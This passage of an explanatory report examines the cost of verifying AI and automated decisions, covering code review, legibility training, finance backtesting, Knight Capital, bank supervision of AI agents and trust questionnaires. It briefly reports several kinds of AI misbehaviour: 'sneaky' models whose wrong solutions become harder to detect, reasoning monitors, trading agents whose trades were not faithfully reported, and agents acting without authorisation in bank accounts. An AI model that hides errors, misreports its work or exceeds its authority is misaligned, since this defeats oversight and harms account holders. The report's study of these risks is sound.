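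Each owner assumes that wages will stay the same when deciding how much to spend on verification. But when all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, so the firms try to hire more staff and wages rise. Higher wages make useful work less profitable, and the agents, whose objectives include profit, go back to diverting some capacity. Verification therefore achieves less than each owner expected. If this were the only effect, people would be better off with slightly less verification.

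Diversion also raises the risk of a common loss that hits every firm, and each owner ignores its own contribution to that risk. This pushes owners towards buying too little verification, so whether they buy too much or too little overall depends on the size of the risk. In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert 37% of their capacity and there is about a 4% chance of losing half of all output. The formulas in the paper's appendix imply that owners in this example buy too little. The two effects would cancel if the chance of a common loss were roughly 1%.

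The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because they assume different things about who bears the harm. In Catalini and colleagues' model, a company can escape most of the harm from its unchecked work. In Pinter's, an owner loses the production that its own agent diverts, and only the common risk falls on others. Catalini and colleagues also take wages as given, so the wage effect can't arise. They treat verification as human work limited by experience, while Pinter assumes firms can buy more of it at a rising price.

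Catalini's assumptions fit MiDAS better, since the people it falsely accused bore most of the harm. Pinter's better describe a firm whose agent wastes the firm's own computing budget. Both papers are theoretical and don't measure how much checking companies do. They agree that firms should put more into checking relative to AI capacity when failures can spread. Pinter finds that moving a little spending from capacity to verification makes people better off as long as diversion carries some common risk.

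### The cost in reviewers' time

Software companies have some of the best data on human checking because they record it. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can review before they are merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a mid-sized company whose technology chief asked them in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without usage limits.

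Output nearly doubled in the tenth month, but each reviewer then had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did. The remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed or had to fix stayed flat.

A flat reversal rate on twice as many changes means about twice as many faulty ones. The rate may have stayed flat because the company had been paying for human review it didn't need, or because automated review made up for the loss. But reversals include only faults that someone noticed, and they don't measure whether people still understand the code, which is another purpose of review. He et al. add that the company was unusually favourable for AI tools, and that developers chose when to start using them.

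Human review is expensive. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a Google figure of about 60 minutes of active work for a developer to get an average change through review, not counting the reviewer's time. At $100 an hour, a review that detects half of all serious faults covers this cost only if the average change carries at least $200 in expected losses from such faults, for example if one change in 50 contains a $10,000 fault.

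Bhati also cites a study of more than 100,000 developers, in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated that tools up to and including autonomous agents raised the number of code changes by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. Review is probably one reason for the gap, though testing and limited demand for new releases could also contribute.

Surveys also suggest that reviewers notice the extra work. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of respondents called low-effort AI-generated pull requests from newcomers a problem, and 25.9% called them a major one. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) tested whether people who used AI tools for reviewing had less difficulty with the volume, and found no such link for any of its four measures of AI use. However, people may turn to these tools because they are already overloaded, which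 would hide a benefit.

Reviewers also seem to do less per line of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments per thousand lines had fallen by roughly half since early 2024. Part of the drop could come from the measure, which counts at most 20 comments per reviewer on each pull request, so very large changes tend to score lower.

### The cost of making a model easier to check

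Developers can also train a model to produce work that people find easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to judge whether solutions were correct. They trained a larger model to write solutions the small model would accept, with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and wrong ones in a "sneaky" role. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones, so similar training could also make a model's mistakes harder to spot.

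Training one model to be both correct and easy to check made it somewhat less accurate than training it only to be correct. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid it by using two models. One solves the problem and stays unchanged, while the other learns to rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check. The paper reports clearer solutions with no loss of accuracy, but it hasn't yet measured whether people check them any better. Running a second model also takes more computing.

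Keeping a model's written reasoning monitorable can also take extra computing. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. A company can therefore replace a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, which gives similar performance and better monitorability but uses more computing in total.

This may still be cheap compared with human review. Suppose the payments agent uses 2 cents of computing per decision and the change doubles that. The extra 2 cents would pay for itself if monitoring caught 2% more of the agent's errors, since 0.002 × 0.02 × $500 is 2 cents. But monitors look for misbehaviour, and most wrong payments may be honest mistakes that leave no sign in the reasoning.

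Cryptographic proofs of which model produced an output cost far more. Guo's overhead of 110 to 190 times applies to each non-linear operation, so the total depends on how much of a model's computation is non-linear. The thesis reports that this overhead matches a proven lower limit up to constant factors, which suggests that better engineering can reduce it only by a limited amount. If a proof made the whole computation 150 times as expensive, a 2-cent decision would cost $3.

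The customer could ask for proofs of a random 1% of decisions, which would bring the average cost per decision down to about 5 cents. The provider would have to supply each proof after delivering the output, so it couldn't know in advance which decisions the customer would pick. If it secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of 10,000 decisions, the customer would have more than a 99% chance of catching it at least once. Spot checks work well here because catching the provider once is enough, whereas spot checks on payments prevent only the errors in the payments checked.

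### Do simpler models have to be less accurate?

All of these costs come from checking a system that is hard to understand. Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that many decisions don't need such a system. They can be made with an interpretable model, which a person can follow directly, such as a short list of rules or a points system. Rudin argues that choosing one usually doesn't reduce accuracy on tabular data, in which each column has a clear meaning, such as income or the number of late payments, although many people assume it does.

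Rudin argues that a dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that the larger this set is, the more likely it is to contain one that people can understand. Rudin also objects to adding a separate explanation to a complex model, which is the usual alternative. Such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it.

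In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that required teams to predict whether people would repay home-equity credit and to explain their predictions. Rudin's team built an interpretable model that combined several small scores, each based on a few related facts about the applicant. It was about as accurate as the complex models the team compared it with.

This is good evidence against assuming a trade-off, but it comes from one modest dataset, and Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more expertise and computing to build. A small difference in accuracy can also matter to a large lender. If a complex model avoided one extra $10,000 default in every 1,000 loans, it would save $10 per loan, possibly more than easier checking would save. Interpretable rules can also be wrong, as the fixed rules in MiDAS were.

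The argument applies only partly to large models. The payments agent reads invoices and emails, and no short list of rules can do that directly. Rudin also discusses interpretable neural networks for images, which compare parts of a picture with known examples. There is no established equivalent for a language model that can handle almost any request.

A company can still limit what it uses the large model for. The payments agent could use a language model to extract the supplier, amount and account number from an invoice, then apply a points system to decide whether to pay. A clerk could check the scoring in seconds, but would still have to compare the extracted details with the invoice to find extraction errors.

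## How are automated decisions in finance tested and supervised?

The results of many financial decisions can be measured in money, often quickly, so finance has some of the oldest tests of automated decisions. A bank usually sees the loss from a bad trade in its accounts the same day, while a company may not find out for months that its payments agent has paid a forged invoice. Bank supervisors have tied capital requirements to one of these tests since the 1990s.

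Markets also make test results harder to interpret. Conditions change, so a model that fitted last year's prices may fail this year. Prices also respond to the system's own orders. In a test on old data, a program can buy a million shares at the recorded price, but in a real market its buying would push the price up.

### Value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day. At the usual 99% level, the actual loss should exceed the estimate on only 1% of days, or two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. To backtest the model, a bank compares its past estimates with what happened and counts the exceedances, the days when it lost more than the estimate. This is a calibration test, because the bank in effect states 99% confidence every day and then checks how often it was right.

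The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, sorts models into three zones by the number of exceedances over 250 days. If the days are independent, the binomial distribution gives a model's chance of falling in each zone. The table compares a correct model with one that has twice the permitted rate of exceedances.

| Zone | Exceedances in 250 days | Correct model (1% of days) | Bad model (2% of days) |
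|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.02% | 3.0% |

A correct model stays in the green zone about 89% of the time and the bad model 44% of the time, so a green result is only weak evidence that a model is right. A red result is much stronger evidence that a model is wrong, because the bad model is more than 100 times as likely as a correct one to produce it. To reflect this uncertainty, the multiplier that sets a bank's capital for trading losses rises with the number of exceedances, by 13% at five, 28% at nine and a third in the red zone.

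A longer test would distinguish the two models better. Over 1,000 trading days, with a cut-off at 15 exceedances, the correct model would fail about 8% of the time and the bad one would pass about 10% of the time. But the test would take four years, and by then the bank will probably have changed both the model and the portfolio.

Kupiec's 1995 test checks whether the number of exceedances differs from the expected number by more than chance would explain. At the conventional 5% significance level, it accepts a model with one to six exceedances over 250 days. It rejects a model with none, because a bank whose losses never exceed its VaR is probably overstating its risk.

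Christoffersen's 1998 test checks whether exceedances cluster. A model with four exceedances in a year, all on consecutive days during a crash, is in the green zone and passes Kupiec's test. But three of the four days that followed an exceedance also had one, compared with one of the roughly 245 other days, which suggests that the model adjusts too slowly when markets become turbulent.

A useless model can pass all of these tests. A bank could report a VaR that is far too high on 99 days and, on the hundredth, one so low that its loss was certain to exceed it. The tests also ignore the size of each loss, so losing $11 million and losing $500 million both count as one exceedance of a $10 million VaR. Partly for this reason, the Basel Committee now bases capital requirements on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, though it still uses VaR exceedances for backtesting.

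### Strategies that look good by chance

A bank usually backtests the VaR model it already uses, but the developer of a trading strategy has often tried many versions and reports only the best. The standard score for a strategy is the Sharpe ratio, its average return minus the return on cash, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. The ratio is normally stated per year.

Suppose a developer tests 100 unrelated trading rules on one year of prices, and none of them works. Their true Sharpe ratios are all zero, but their measured ratios vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. The best of the 100 will have a measured ratio of about 2.5 on average, which would look excellent if the developer reported only that rule. The best of ten would average about 1.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. With five years of prices, the best of 100 would average only 1.1, because luck matters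 less over a longer record.

Bailey and López de Prado proposed the deflated Sharpe ratio in 2014 to correct for this. Despite its name, it is a probability. The calculation starts with the winner's Sharpe ratio, subtracts the highest ratio expected from the same number of unskilled trials, and divides the difference by its standard error, which depends on the length of the record and on how lopsided and extreme the returns are. The normal distribution then converts the result into a probability. In the example, a winner with a Sharpe ratio of 2.5 gets about 50%, compared with more than 99% without the correction, and one with 3.5 gets about 84%.

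The probability of backtest overfitting, which the same two researchers developed with Borwein and Zhu, tests a developer's method for choosing a strategy. The developer divides the price history into blocks, say 16, and picks the strategy that does best on eight of them. She then ranks that strategy among all the candidates on the other eight, and repeats this for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks. The probability of overfitting is the share of these splits in which the chosen strategy ranks in the bottom half on the other eight blocks. If the chosen strategy does no better than a random pick, the probability will be around 50%.

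A strategy can have a low figure and still lose money if it consistently loses less than the alternatives. Both methods also need a complete record of the failed trials. If a developer tries 1,000 rules but reports only ten, the results will make the strategy look better than it is.

### Language-model trading agents

Language models make it easy to produce many trading strategies, because every change of model, prompt or memory setting creates another trial. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, examined 18 studies of trading with language models and found none that had applied either of these corrections. In one study, FinMem's developers chose the risk setting that earned the most during the test itself. Of the ten studies with real market prices and complete dates, eight ran no continuous test of a year or longer. Xu and colleagues picked the studies to cover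 the main designs, so these proportions don't describe the whole field.

FinMem's results were also fragile. Its reported 23.26% return on Microsoft shares became a 22.04% loss over a slightly different period with trading costs included, according to *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Trading costs alone can ruin a strategy that trades often. A strategy that turns over its whole portfolio every day and pays 0.1% each time loses about 25% of its capital a year to these costs.

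Longer tests have mostly been unfavourable to language-model investing strategies. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) extended earlier tests of individual shares to as long as two decades, from 2004 to 2024. Buying and holding was among the best strategies for most of the shares, and the language-model strategies clearly did best only on Tesla.

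*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Jackson Wang, 2026) reports what is probably the most informative recent test. Six models traded 56 large US stocks in three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and January to November 2026. After every fifth trading day, each agent received prices, indicators and headlines and chose what to buy and sell. The test software filled its orders at the next day's opening price and charged realistic costs. In 91 runs, no agent had a statistically significant alpha, the return left after subtracting what its exposure to the market and to styles such as growth stocks would have earned. Those exposures accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. A simple trend-following rule made more money than any of the agents.

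The experiment also shows that a single run is weak evidence of a model's performance. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, compared with 8.7 points between the best and worst models of 2026.

Failing to find significant alpha is limited evidence that an agent has no skill. Among the 26 leaderboard entries Wang started from, the 95% interval for a run's Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 wide, so an agent with a true ratio of 1, higher than most fund managers achieve, would often look no different from one with no skill. His test of single decisions, which avoids some of this problem, compared each decision with the same decision on a random stock from the same sector on the same day. The agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 would mean no skill. Wang is the sole author and was testing his own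 software. The commercial models were mid-sized, so larger ones might do better.

Another problem with backtesting language models is that their training data may already show how prices moved. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69, but fell to 0.25 for dates after its training data ended. The effect of such recall on returns may depend on how often an agent trades. *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026) cites work by Didisheim and colleagues that found a small bias in annual predictions and a much larger one at high frequency.

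Hiding company names and dates reduces this leakage, but Xu and colleagues point out that a model may still recognise the episode from context. Testing only on dates after the training data ends avoids most of the problem, but the test period is then short and covers only one kind of market.

A test on past data can also use news before it was published. Wang tested a rule that buys after good earnings headlines and sells short after bad ones. It earned 0.32% per trade when he matched headlines to prices by calendar date and traded at the close, but this meant trading on news that came out after the market closed. When he used each headline only after its publication time and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

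Live tests rule out both kinds of leakage. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that agents often beat buying and holding, with one earning 8.61% on Tesla shares. But results varied widely across agents and assets, and no model was consistently best, so some of the winners may have been lucky. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran for 50 days and found that doing well in one market did not predict doing well in another. High scores on general tests of language models didn't reliably predict trading results either.

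Like a gain, a loss can give a misleading picture of how well an agent chooses trades. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), an agent built on a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, lost 2.77% over four prediction markets, while a program that traded at random lost only 0.13%. But the agent traded 2,077 contracts and the random program 83, so the agent lost about 5.3 cents per contract and the random program 6.2 cents. The agent's trades were therefore no worse than random ones, and it lost more because it traded 25 times as many contracts.

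Returns also don't show whether an agent reports its trades truthfully. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) audited 13 models trading Chinese shares in real time. It checked whether each trade was faithfully reported, supported by the available evidence and consistent with the state of the account. Of 1,070 trading points, 73% had at least one gap, most often in the evidence. The rate for individual models ranged from 52% to 91%. The audit is closer to a test of verifiability than of skill, so a profitable agent could do badly on it.

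Agents already trade with real money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts that users funded with cryptocurrency and agents ran for 21 days in early 2026. It reports that the software around the model, rather than the model alone, determined how the agents behaved. Similarly, instructing Wang's agents to hold 30% cash in uncertain markets cut the share that GPT-5.6 Luna held in stocks by 30 percentage points. His agents could follow a rule reliably even though they showed no skill at picking stocks.

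### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million because of a software error that lasted 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the causes in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

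In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". These messages weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending orders after filling the customer's order. From 212 customer orders, the program made 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

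Staff tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, so those servers began to run Power Peg too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion.

The SEC's order identifies several controls that Knight lacked. The table sets them out in the order in which they could have helped.

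| When | Missing control | What it would probably have done |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Retest the old function after moving its counter | Shown that it no longer stopped |
| July 2012 | Have a second technician check the servers | Found the server without the new code |
| 8:01 on 1 August | Treat the error emails as alerts | Given staff 89 minutes to find the fault |
| After 9:30 | Compare orders leaving the program with those entering it | Revealed the excess orders almost at once |
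| After 9:30 | Block new orders once the firm reaches a capital limit | Kept the loss small, whatever the cause |

The loss came from a combination of old code, a reused setting and one missed server. The new code worked, so measuring its reliability wouldn't have prevented the loss. A test of the complete installation might have found the fault, but only if someone had thought to test every server, whereas a capital limit doesn't require anyone to foresee it.

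Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but the limit wasn't connected to the system that sent orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at that limit would have stopped the program within about a second, and one at $100 million would have stopped it in roughly 40 seconds. Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen that didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

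Knight's trading also moved market prices. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. A backtest at recorded prices would have missed the part of the loss caused by these price moves.

### Limits that work without trusting the model

US rules already required such a limit. Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers with market access to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, have erroneous prices or sizes, or look like duplicates. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Because of a drafting error, Knight's chief executive certified in March 2012 only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

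European rules, in force since 2018, are more detailed about trading programs. Under the EU's MiFID II directive and the RTS 6 regulation, a firm must test its algorithms in an environment separate from live trading and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. It must cap the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages it sends. A throttle must switch off a strategy after a set number of repeated executions and keep it off until a designated staff member turns it back on. Monitoring systems must produce alerts within five seconds of an event. The throttle rule would clearly have applied to Knight's program, which kept sending orders for customers whose orders had already been filled.

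These controls are a form of runtime assurance, so they apply equally to a fixed formula and a language model. They limit how much a firm can lose before it stops trading, but they don't improve its decisions. An agent that buys mediocre shares in modest amounts, as Wang's agents did, would never trigger them. A limit can also halt a sound strategy on an unusually busy day, so firms have to set it well above normal trading levels.

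### What supervisors ask about models

The main US guidance on financial models was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 until April 2026, when the Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

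The new guidance keeps three parts of validation. Reviewers examine whether a model's design and assumptions make sense, compare its outputs with what happened (as in VaR backtesting), and monitor whether it still works as conditions change. The guidance also keeps "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough standing to get a model changed. But banks now have more discretion. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, while the new guidance lets the frequency depend on the circumstances. Supervisors also won't criticise a bank merely for not following the guidance.

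The guidance also excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. This exclusion would probably have covered Knight's order program and the logic trees in MiDAS if a bank had used them. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents too, because they are new and changing quickly, but banks are still expected to have suitable controls for them.

In November 2026 the OCC partly filled this gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework that helps its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI in general. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the framework's main principle is that controls should become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. A simple rules-based program that can start transactions may therefore need more control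 than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

The OCC's framework suggests that banks define in testable terms what an agent may do. An action outside that definition may count as a control failure even if its result looks reasonable. The OCC also recognises, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or its supplier updates it. This fits the earlier finding that, strictly, each update restarts the count of error-free decisions. But the framework creates no new requirements and sets no error rate or sample size, so two examiners could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same agent.

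US supervisors had already been asking banks what limits apply to agents, whether banks can trace agents' decisions and how they would shut the agents down, according to a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Meanwhile, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from a serious disruption.

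In its model-risk principles, in force since May 2024, the Bank of England asks banks to consider applying the same discipline to complex fixed rules that materially affect decisions as they do to models. This is a broader scope than in the US guidance. In an April 2025 report on AI, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee also considered risks that no single bank's validation would find. Many firms using similar models could all sell at once, and a trading model might learn to act in ways that make market stress more likely because stress is profitable.

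The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, raised similar concerns in November 2024 about correlated trading and reliance on a few suppliers. Its October 2025 report on how authorities could monitor these risks found that most were at an early stage of doing so and had significant gaps in their data. If ten banks rent the same language model, all ten may validate it successfully and miss the same fault, just as separately written programs can fail on the same input.

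In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines that explicitly cover AI agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it.

### Validating credit decisions

A lender often waits a year or more to learn whether a loan was a good decision, much longer than a trader waits for the result of a trade. The lender therefore validates a credit model on past loans, ideally ones made after the loans used to build it, to check whether the model still works when conditions have changed.

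Lenders measure discrimination as the chance that a borrower who repaid had a better score than one who defaulted. They often convert it to a Gini coefficient by doubling it and subtracting 1, so a 75% chance becomes 0.50. They also check calibration by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones. Suppose a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default, and 260 do. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be 14, so an excess of 60 would be strong evidence that the model understates risk. But a recession raises many borrowers' risk at the same time, so the excess could mean that the model is wrong or that the economy had a bad year, and one year of data may not distinguish the two.

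A lender can't see all of its model's errors, because it finds out whether the people it accepted repay but not whether those it refused would have. If the model wrongly refuses creditworthy people, its results can still look excellent. Statisticians try to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, but the lender can't check the assumptions behind these estimates from its own loans.

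The lender could instead approve a few refused applicants at random. Suppose it lends to 100 of them, 15% default and each default costs $5,000. The experiment would cost $75,000, less the interest the others pay, and would estimate the default rate only to within about 7 percentage points. Lenders may not do this more often because they have to put money at risk deliberately to check their decisions.

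Good average results can also hide worse results for some groups, so lenders compare error rates and approval rates across groups. US law requires lenders to give applicants specific reasons for a refusal, which is easier with an interpretable scoring model. Applicants who know the reasons can correct errors, such as a wrong income figure or a listed debt that belongs to someone else.

The OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models when the new model guidance came out in April 2026. Conventional scoring models still fall under the general guidance. A language model that reads applications and decides on loans would instead fall under the framework for examiners, which singles out real-time credit decisions for closer attention, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*.

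### Agents that make payments

The same article lists payment agents among the uses that examiners may look at more closely, but there is little public evidence on how reliable these agents are. Simulated customer-service agents have often charged or refunded the wrong amount, but there seem to be no published loss rates for payment agents in real use comparable to Waymo's crash rates. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* mentions lawmakers' concern about reports that outside AI agents had acted without authorisation in people's bank accounts. Without the number of accounts involved, such reports can't show how common the problem is. One senator also warned that agents checking for risk on depositors' behalf could set off a bank run, a version of the Bank of England's worry about similar models.

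Payment companies have concentrated on proving that a customer authorised a purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has the customer sign a digital record of what the agent may buy. A bank can check the signature with little computation and near certainty. But a valid signature doesn't show that the agent chose the right product or that the seller is honest.

A payment limit gives more protection against a wrong decision. Suppose the bank limits the company's payments agent to sending a total of $200,000 a day to accounts it has never paid before. The bank would refuse the $300,000 transfer to the fraudster in the earlier example, even if the agent was certain the invoice was genuine. If the company reviews new accounts every two days, it can lose at most $400,000 this way between reviews, whatever the agent's error rate. Genuine payments above the limit would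 have to wait for a person. The company can test the limit by trying to send $200,001 to a new account it controls and seeing whether the bank refuses.

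## How is people's trust in an automated system measured?

A payment limit works whether or not people trust the payments agent, but trust can affect how clerks handle payments below the limit. A clerk who trusts the agent may leave an odd-looking payment alone, while one who distrusts it may redo correct work. Because trust is an attitude, researchers usually measure it by asking people. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires.

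The Trust in Automation Scale is the most popular questionnaire for measuring people's trust in an automated system. Razin and Feigh (2023) reviewed 173 experiments in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* and found that about 22% of them used it.

### Twelve statements about a system

The scale has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, for example that the system deceives people, that its actions will do harm or that the respondent is wary of it. The other seven express trust, for example that the system is dependable or that the respondent feels confident in it. To get a single score, researchers subtract each distrust rating from 8, so that a 2 becomes a 6, then average all 12 ratings.

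To build the trust scale in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998; journal version 2000), Jian, Bisantz and colleagues started with 138 words from earlier questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged which words related to trust and described trust and distrust in their own words. The team dropped unrelated and ambiguous words and added new ones, which left 96. Another 120 students rated how closely each word related to trust or to distrust. In a final experiment, people judged how similar pairs of words were, and the team sorted the words into 12 clusters and wrote a statement for each.

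People almost never linked the same word to both trust and distrust. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was about −0.95, so Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites and that one score can measure both. But people were rating words, so the correlation shows that "honesty" and "deception" have opposite meanings, not whether a person can both trust and distrust the same system.

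The scale became popular despite limited early testing. George Mason University's HRI Scale Database (2025), which appraises questionnaires used in research on robots, found that the original paper met only 6 of 13 quality criteria. The experiments tested words, but the final scale consists of statements, and the paper doesn't report how the words were turned into statements or whether anyone tested the statements. It also reports no test of the scale's reliability or validity.

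The statement about how familiar the respondent is with the system looks out of place. Some of the students had judged familiarity unrelated to trust, but the team kept the word because earlier questionnaires had used it. If a clerk's familiarity rating rises from 1 to 7 after a month with the payments agent and their other ratings stay the same, their measured trust rises by half a point.

### How well the scale predicts intentions

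The scale had been in use for over twenty years when McGrath and colleagues tested it more thoroughly in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025). In their first study, 270 Americans each read a short scenario about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant that helps choose a phone plan, or an app that diagnoses illness. The system performed well in half of the scenarios and badly in the other half. A second study with another 270 people instead varied the system's integrity, meaning whether it acted fairly and in the user's interest. It also replaced the medical app with one for booking flights.

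People gave the better systems much higher trust scores, with a difference of 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations for every system in both studies. This shows that the scale is sensitive to what people learn about a system. People who generally trust machines also tended to give higher scores, but scores had little consistent connection with how much someone trusts other people.

McGrath and colleagues then asked whether people would follow the system's recommendations. In the second study, age, gender, education, general trust in people and machines, and the version of the scenario together explained 30% to 55% of the variation in people's intentions to follow the recommendations. Adding the trust score raised the share explained to more than 70% for every system.

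This is strong evidence that the scale predicts intentions, but part of the match probably comes from the method. In the same survey, and on similar seven-point scales, participants rated statements such as "I can trust the system" and then whether they would follow its advice. Someone who wants to appear consistent will give similar answers to both. More importantly, nobody in these studies used a system or had anything to lose by relying on it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that social pressure or the difficulty of an action, for example, can stop people from acting on their intentions, and they call for tests against actual behaviour.

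They also developed a three-item version for when 12 questions would take too long. Respondents rate whether they are confident in the system, find it reliable and can trust it. In the first two studies, these items had correlated most strongly with the rest of the scale and with people's intentions. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, some participants completed the full scale and others the short one after a scenario about the virtual assistant. Both versions detected differences in performance and integrity, and they predicted intentions about equally well. The short form detected unfair behaviour even though none of its items mentions fairness.

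The short form's three items are nearly the same question. Their Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to different items agree, was 0.97, and Razin and Feigh treat values above 0.95 as a sign of redundancy. The repetition helps average out careless answers, but the short form can't show why someone distrusts a system.

### Are trust and distrust separate?

Researchers use factor analysis to test whether a questionnaire measures one thing or several, by checking whether a single underlying quantity can account for the correlations between its items. McGrath and colleagues found two groups of items, which roughly matched the trust and distrust statements. They still considered the overall score usable because answers across all 12 items agreed closely.

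Scharowski and colleagues disagree that trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single scale. They showed 1,485 Americans two short videos each, one of an automated vehicle and one of a chatbot. The system worked properly in one video and failed in the other. In the failures, the vehicle seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, or the chatbot claimed, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5,000. A model with a single factor fitted people's answers badly on all three measures of fit, while a model with separate factors for trust and distrust met the usual standard on two of the three. The correlation between people's trust and distrust scores was −0.70, much weaker than the −0.95 that Jian and colleagues had found for words.

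They therefore advise against the single score. The table shows their average results, with the single score those averages imply in the last column.

| Video | Trust (7 items) | Distrust (5 items) | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 | 5.04 |
| Vehicle, safe driving | 4.10 | 2.90 | 4.52 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 | 2.50 |
| Vehicle, ignores pedestrian | 2.06 | 4.95 | 2.47 |

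The single score works about as well as two scores for comparing these four groups, because distrust was high wherever trust was low. But it can be misleading for individuals. Suppose a new clerk who knows nothing about the payments agent answers 2 to all 12 statements. An experienced clerk has seen the agent handle thousands of routine invoices correctly but fall for several forged ones, so she averages 5 on the trust items and 6.2 on the distrust items. Both get a single score of 3.7, though the new clerk needs information about the agent and the experienced one may already know which payments to check.

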